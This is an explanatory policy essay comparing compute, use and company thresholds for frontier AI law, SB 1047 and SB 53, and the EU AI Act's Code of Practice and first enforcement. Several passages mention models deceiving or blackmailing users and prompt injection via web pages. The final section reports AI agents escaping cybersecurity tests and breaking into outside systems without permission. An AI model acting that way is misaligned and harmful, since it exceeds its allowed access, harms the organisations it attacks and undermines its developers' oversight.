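Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then largely determine which safeguards it needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar division, using compute to pick out models for scrutiny and measured capabilities to trigger further safety measures. On this view, the complaint that compute predicts danger badly is misplaced, because nobody should use compute to decide how dangerous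 a model is.

Using a compute threshold as a first filter, with tests to follow, is a good answer to the worry about covering too many models. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, its developer has only had to file a report and run some tests. The answer is much weaker for models below the threshold, because a small reasoning model with a dangerous capability would never be tested.

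So regulators also need a way to cover models below the compute threshold. In the EU, the European Commission can designate such a model based on factors like its benchmark results, the size of its training data or its number of users. Having 10,000 registered business users is one marker of wide reach. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that the threshold doesn't capture. These powers are sensible, but they depend on officials noticing the model. Caputo expected the 10^25 threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff, who can at least use the threshold to decide where to look.

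Toner and Fist raise the opposite possibility, that rules could cover companies broadly and exempt those that show they behave responsibly. American copyright law has a similar exemption for websites that remove pirated material when the owner asks. This approach would cover more of the small models, but many harmless developers would have to apply for an exemption.

A law that covers models based on their dangerous capabilities, rather than using compute as a proxy, gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. Somebody has to find a capability before the law applies, and that is usually the developer. A company could therefore avoid legal duties by not checking whether its model can help make a weapon. A compute threshold doesn't have this problem because it applies whether or not the developer knows what the model can do.

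### Regulating uses

Some critics of compute thresholds would regulate how people use models instead of the models themselves, so nobody would have to count the operations used in training. Developers could experiment freely, and the law would apply where the harm occurs. Lending law already works this way, and the supervisors who enforce it know what unfair lending looks like.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, make the opposing case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that rules about uses come too late for the risks that are special to frontier AI. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this, let alone fix it, and some of them may be its victims. Putting duties on users would make little sense as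 a protection against a model that blackmails them. Regulating uses would also require legislators to predict what people will do with a technology that may create entirely new activities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that use-based rules are lighter. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influenced decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

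This example shows that a use-based law can be very burdensome, but not that it has to be. A tighter definition of "decision" would remove many of the absurd cases. HB 1709 was also a form of civil rights law, aimed at discrimination, and a law restricted to a few catastrophic uses would affect far fewer businesses. The objection about timing is stronger, because even a well-drafted rule about use can't apply to a model that someone steals before its release, and a terrorist would ignore the rule anyway.

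### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The proposal addresses only who the law covers and what kinds of conduct it can regulate, so the duties could be as light as disclosure or as strict as the supervision of nuclear plants.

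Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. Approving each drug makes sense because nothing a company does after shipping a pill will normally make that pill more dangerous. A safe bank account, however, can become risky overnight if something fails inside the bank. They think a widely used AI system is more like the account because its safety depends on continuous monitoring, for example for jailbreaks or for hidden instructions on web pages that an AI agent reads.

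A company-based law could also address dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system, each far below the compute threshold. It might also keep a capable agent with little knowledge alongside a weaker model with extensive knowledge of pathogens, which could be more dangerous together than either alone.

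Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also has the practical advantage of not depending on a definition of a "new" model. A law that requires a report on each new model needs one, and it is hard to write because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. Under their approach, a company could report at regular intervals on any major capability it had found in any of its systems. Between those reports, it could disclose a big change when it decided to make one, whether or not it called the result a new model.

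The events of 2025 support using a developer's spending as the trigger for regulation. OpenAI's final training run apparently shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, as much of the work moved into experiments. But Epoch AI, working from reported projections, estimated that the company's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a spending rule would have covered OpenAI throughout.

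According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion trigger could easily have missed it in 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected their trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, yet Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, nearly as fast as frontier training compute. They are still probably right about small companies, because most start-ups will remain unable to spend a billion dollars, while the price of 10^26 operations keeps falling.

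A developer could try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Small developers are a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues warn against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. Counting only AI spending excludes a supermarket chain that is trying out chatbots, but it still misses a small developer with a powerful model.

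A law could combine the approaches by using a compute threshold to identify a developer and then regulating the whole company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. Several American laws and bills add a test of company size to the compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act has tiers based on spending and revenue. Four hypothetical cases show what the approaches would miss if used alone.

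| Case | Rule for models above 10^26 operations | Rule for particular uses | Rule for companies spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's small reasoning model is very good at hacking | Probably misses it | Reaches only users who obey the law | Applies |
| Spies steal a leading developer's secret training method | Misses it | Misses it | Applies |
| A bank rejects borrowers unfairly with an old, cheap model | Misses it | Applies | Misses it |
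| A start-up publishes a small model that can help to design a pathogen | Misses it | Reaches only users who obey the law | Misses it |

The start-up is the hardest case. If frontier capabilities reach personal computers within a year, a law for large developers gives society some warning but doesn't stop those capabilities from spreading. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such controls would work without close cooperation between governments. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the newest models for defence.

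## California's SB 1047 and the attempt to impose a duty of care

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have let the state's Attorney General sue careless developers, but it would not have required developers to get permission to train or release a model. Supporters argued that it merely formalised promises about testing and safety planning that most developers had already made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank.

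### The models and harms it covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost threshold would have helped exempt small companies as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

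A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would itself have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

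The bill named four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
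- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill's definition of "critical harm" didn't specify how many casualties count as "mass". A coalition of business groups complained, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing. It would include a phishing campaign only if the campaign caused half a billion dollars of damage or comparably grave harm.

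### What a developer would have had to do

The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to promptly stop the training and shut down every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, an early version of what later laws call a frontier AI framework. The protocol set out how the developer would test the model, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it annually and publish it, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

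Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the release. The same rules applied to a model the company used only internally, unless the company was just training or evaluating the model. In this respect SB 1047 went further than Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill of 2025, which bans only release outside the company.

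From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill defined such a cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

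Employees could report a developer to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It applied to warnings about models below the thresholds, even if the employer had broken no law.

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty if a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with a $500 million disaster. Damages, including punitive damages, were the larger financial threat, and the Attorney General could seek those too. A court could also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before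 anyone was harmed.

### The amendments of summer 2024

Earlier versions were stricter. They would have required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe, and created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Falsely certifying compliance could have been perjury. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature that it did not support the bill but would if Wiener made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to let companies write their own safety plans and, before any disaster, to penalize them mainly for lacking a plan or lying about it. After a disaster, companies would be liable if a poor plan had contributed to it. Wiener accepted some of these requests in mid-August.

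| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| Before harm, act only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation |
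| Consider the quality of the safety plan in judging reasonable care | Added, with three other factors |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million, and at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Stayed at 72 hours |

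The bill therefore lost its criminal penalties, but it kept some enforcement before harm occurred and some new bureaucracy. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a Board of Frontier Models remained to oversee the agency's work and grew from five members to nine. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Another change was less favorable to the companies: the final text moved the start of outside audits to 2026, from the 2028 date that a committee of the California State Assembly had earlier proposed.

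Anthropic is the clearest case of a critic that softened its position. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. In the same letter, Anthropic (2024) still called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". Most other opponents did not change their positions. Meta restated its opposition after the bill passed, CalMatters (2024) reported, and OpenAI also opposed it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems". The best-known supporters included Elon Musk and two of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

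It is a little uncomfortable that Anthropic helped amend a bill that would have bound it. But the $10 million floor for fine-tuning would mostly have protected smaller firms, and Anthropic failed to get several changes that would have benefited it.

### Reasonable care without an industry standard

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition thought "reasonable care" was too vague for dangers nobody had yet seen. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a third party using it to cause critical harm. Anthropic had raised a similar difficulty. Its senior staff spent months drafting the industry's first safety policy of this kind, yet they still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. If a company struggles to interpret its own policy, a judge is unlikely to find it easier to decide what a reasonable policy would have been.

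In answer to the coalition's question, reasonable care doesn't mean eliminating risk; a careful driver can still hit somebody. Calvin points out that it is the most common standard in existing American liability law. According to an article in Lawfare, developers already owe this duty in general, and courts determine what it requires from sources including precedent, expert opinion and industry standards. If there is no industry standard, courts can still use the other sources.

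SB 1047 also gave courts four factors to consider, none of them conclusive: how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Suppose three companies have comparable models. Two of them hire biologists to test whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The third gives its model a multiple-choice quiz and leaves out half the safeguards it promised in its own protocol. A court could find the third company careless without an official standard. But if all three ran the same thorough tests and missed the same capability, comparing them would not show whether they had been careless, and the experts would probably disagree. Competition could also push all three to skip the same precautions. A court could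 still find them all careless, since the comparison was only one factor, but it would need some other idea of good practice.

This vagueness is a bigger problem before an accident than after one. After an accident, a court knows what went wrong and can ask which precaution would have prevented it. To stop a release in advance, the Attorney General would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and would have faced the same lack of trusted tests as a licensing authority. Calvin replies that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That high bar should reassure developers, but it would also have made the ban on unreasonably risky releases hard to use against a serious but uncertain danger.

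Some critics wanted a tougher rule that would apply regardless of how much care developers took. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on an earlier version of the bill argued that developers should pay for catastrophic harm whether or not the Attorney General could prove that their safety plans were inadequate.

### Answering for what others do with an open-weight model

Developers of open-weight models had particular reason to worry because they cannot supervise the people who download their models. The Chamber's coalition compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around the engine. The coalition also gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used.

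The engine comparison is wrong about the final text in one respect, because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The duties that depend on control also applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model on a stranger's computer. A developer was responsible only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". In Calvin's example, a developer would not be responsible if a malicious actor modified its model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, because the original gave the actor no advantage.

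Anthropic argued more generally that those who train models have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't realistically stop one from using a laptop to do so. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The developer of such a model mainly controls whether to publish it. The bill focused on that decision and required the protocol to explain how the developer's tests dealt with modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

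So the developer in the coalition's example would have had to consider what the model could do after a modest amount of fine-tuning on weapons data. If it could then give competent guidance on making a pathogen, and nothing already available could, publishing the model would have been hard to defend. The coalition was probably right that the bill ruled out open release in that case, but preventing such releases was one of the bill's purposes. The coalition's claim looks exaggerated for a model that added little to what people could already do.

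The bill excluded harms from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere, and that wording would have caused trouble. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the law's ordinary person seems to know very little, so a developer might be liable for repeating quite basic facts about computers. Wiener's side had a legitimate concern. Calvin describes an expert synthesis of obscure but public virology papers that helps somebody release a bioweapon. But a lot of information falls between a textbook and that kind of synthesis, and the phrase "ordinary person" doesn't make clear how much of it is excluded.

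The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", its term for copies and modified versions. Read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a criminal who spent $50,000 removing a model's safeguards would have produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a mistake the drafters made when they added the $10 million minimum. The original developer could still have been responsible, because its own model could have materially enabled the harm, but its lawyers could have used the definition to dispute its responsibility.

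### Model size and the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on large models. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.

This prediction has held up well, since leading reasoning models such as o3 probably stayed below 10^26 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model trained with half as many costs $50 million and remains exempt at any compute threshold.

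Still, missing some dangerous models is a strange reason to veto a bill. Such a bill should be broadened, for example with a power like the European Commission's to designate models below its threshold. The veto left California without these duties even for large models. The bill's defenders also had a reason for leaving small developers out. Anthropic thought companies like itself could manage the compliance work, and the thresholds largely exempted smaller developers. Extending the same protocols and annual audits to every model that might be dangerous would have brought back the burden on start-ups that opponents had complained about.

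Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But the same model can suggest recipes to one customer and discuss pathogens with another. A supermarket that built a recipe assistant on a covered model would have had no duties under the bill unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The developer would have had to test the model for its dangers once, whatever the supermarket did.

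His last argument was that regulation should rest on empirical evidence, including work then under way at the federal AI Safety Institute. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. The test records, audits and incident reports that SB 1047 called for would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted. His argument is stronger against the ban on unreasonably risky releases, because enforcing that ban would have required good evidence from the start.

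### What later bills kept

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise on a different approach. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, its whistleblower protection, its plan for a public computing cluster and its 10^26 threshold. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline.

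SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, its compulsory annual audits and its shutdown requirement. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one announcement of the new bill with "No liability." When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." That phrase slightly overstates how prescriptive the final SB 1047 was, because the bill let developers choose their own tests.

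Under SB 1047, a developer could have followed its own policy fully and still lost in court because the policy was bad. The blogger Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summed up most of the vetoed bill's demands as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it", which understates what SB 1047 required but fairly describes SB 53.

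## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

European Union officials can hold a developer to its own safety plan, reject the plan as inadequate, demand stronger safeguards and fine a developer that refuses. This authority comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models themselves. The chapter has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the chapter until 2 August 2026.

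### Which models pose a systemic risk

According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The company that puts the model on the market (the "provider" under the Act) has to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

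The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and "can be propagated at scale". This definition is broader than the American idea of catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum number of deaths, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and includes harm to fundamental rights. A model that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people might therefore qualify.

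A provider can contest the presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can include arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations that translates well but is far behind the leading models at programming, biology and planning. The company could submit test results showing this, and the Commission would decide whether they were convincing. If the Commission has itself designated a model below the threshold, the provider can ask it to reassess the designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

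### Four duties and no measure of enough

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has four duties. It must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by having testers try to make the model misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. And it must give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

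The article doesn't specify how much a provider must do. It refers to standardised protocols, but nobody had agreed on a set. Slightly reducing the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen could count as "mitigating" it, and so could almost eliminating that risk. The legislators had good reason to be vague, since they settled the main points in December 2023, before reasoning models existed.

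The AI Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which providers can use to show compliance until Europe's standards bodies produce formal standards. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the four duties. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a formal standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### How the Code took shape

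The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics and campaigners. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three with systemic risk, including one on technical safeguards chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and invited comments on each. They missed a May deadline and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

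The chairs said in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding detail and making the demands proportionate. By March they were mainly simplifying, according to the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final Code has ten, partly because the chairs moved some separate commitments, such as those on outside evaluators and on employees who raise concerns, into broader ones.

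The list of risks changed more. The first draft named six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final text requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but which of these they assess depends on what they find.

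*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

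### What a signatory has to do

The safety and security chapter describes a cycle that a company repeats as its model changes:

1. Write a framework that explains how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, including when it will run lighter tests during development. The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's summary, explains.
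2. Identify the risks and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.
3. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The company normally has to bring in independent evaluators too.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
5. Add safeguards, such as filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour or giving access in stages, and protect the model from theft.
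6. Send the AI Office a Model Report on all this before putting the model on the market.
7. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. The company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

If the answer at step 4 is no, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. The company has to give the AI Office a Model Report, but it can release the model without waiting for approval. The public sees less than it does under SB 53. The AI Office gets the full framework, but the company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

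### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The fourth step is the most important, and the Code leaves the company to set its own criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin in case testing didn't bring out the model's full abilities or users get round the safeguards.

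Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen. It gives two groups of 50 novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Five people (10%) succeed in the group with only a search engine, and 12 (24%) succeed in the group with the model, so the model raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. The company's framework treats a rise of 20 points as unacceptable, so on the raw result the company can release the model.

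If the company adds a safety margin of ten points to allow for more skilful users and later improvements, it has to treat the rise as 24 points, and the risk is no longer acceptable. Even this margin may be too small. With groups of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from roughly zero to 28 points, so the true rise could be well above the limit and the test could miss it by chance.

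A bigger difficulty is that companies choose the limit themselves. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a number, so one company could choose 20 and a rival 40. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to set the limit just above its latest test results. Requiring a tier that the company's models haven't reached does little to prevent this, because the company can add a higher tier whenever its models improve.

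The duty to justify the criteria is the main protection. In the example, the company would have to explain why a rise of 19 points is tolerable, perhaps by estimating how many people would try to make a weapon and what else would stop them. If a rival's limit were 40, the AI Office could ask it to explain the difference. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also says appropriate measures will often require a company to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company with much weaker tests than its competitors would struggle to meet that standard.

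Comparing companies doesn't help if they all choose lenient limits, which was also a weakness of SB 1047's test of reasonable care. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that industry-led safety standards with government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom". Shared standards would make a careless company easier to spot, but the companies being compared would have written them. It seems reasonable to let companies propose the limits while nobody knows the right ones, but officials must then be able to judge whether the companies' justifications are sound.

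### Complaints about weight, vagueness and speed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, such as Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models, by two years. They said the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The Commission kept to its timetable for these models, and Mistral signed the Code a few weeks later.

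The complaint that the Code is too burdensome is fairly weak for the safety duties, which apply only to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers" of the most advanced models. The biggest signatories were already writing their own safety frameworks. The Code's vagueness is a more serious problem, but a precise list of tests could easily be more burdensome and go out of date sooner. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't obviously reduce its uncertainty, since it still has the same duties and now has to persuade the Commission that it meets them without using the Code's template.

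The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is a long time in AI. Phrases such as "state of the art" allow the requirements to tighten without a new draft, but only if staff at the AI Office know what the state of the art is.

The office may not have enough such people. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Before enforcement began, the Commission said the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, called the staffing nowhere near sufficient.

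The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require the provider to give them technical access, under a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The panel of scientists that watches for overlooked models also advises the Commission, and needs only a simple majority to raise an alert, according to the institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Experts can do little without access to the model, though. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export-control order, and an EU official told the news agency AFP that the same thing could happen again.

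### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026, days before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act with a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

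For developers of these models, the main change was in who supervises their products. The European Commission wanted to centralise oversight in the AI Office so that a developer would not face several national regulators. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office now oversees systems built by the same company, or corporate group, as the underlying model. If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, but a national authority normally supervises a chatbot that an unrelated start-up builds on that model. Stieffatre's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that member states had sought during the negotiations to limit some of the office's freedom in exchange for a firmer basis for its investigations.

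### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce the model's risks. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the civil penalties in SB 1047.

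The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right for all of them, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the 26th that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests. Many of the requests were about copyright and missing summaries of training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release.

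News reports described the requests as binding, although each was titled "Simple request for information". A company can ignore a simple request about the AI systems that the office supervises, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Requests to model providers, however, are legally binding according to Mondaq, and Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with one.

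Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers had not received a request because officials had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

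### Models that escape during testing

Both American companies had disclosed serious incidents that summer. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. More than 700 agents, running on two OpenAI models, took part in the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then revealed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. The company's testing partner had set up the tests wrongly, so the model had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports.

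The Code requires signatories to prepare for this kind of loss of control, but it is unclear whether the Act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argued that this left Europeans "unprotected", especially because the EU had shelved its plans for AI liability rules.

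The Commission rejects this reading. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The text gives the Commission some support, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the exemption in Article 2 does not extend to testing "in real world conditions". But that phrase normally refers to a planned test outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to attack strangers. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model that escaped was already on sale, because the exemption covers only the period before release.

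The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market, and Hugging Face is an American company. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Such gaps in developers' knowledge weaken any duty to report incidents. Under the Code, for example, the five days a company has to report a cybersecurity breach start only when it becomes aware of the breach.

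The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Some earlier news reports had mentioned an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules.

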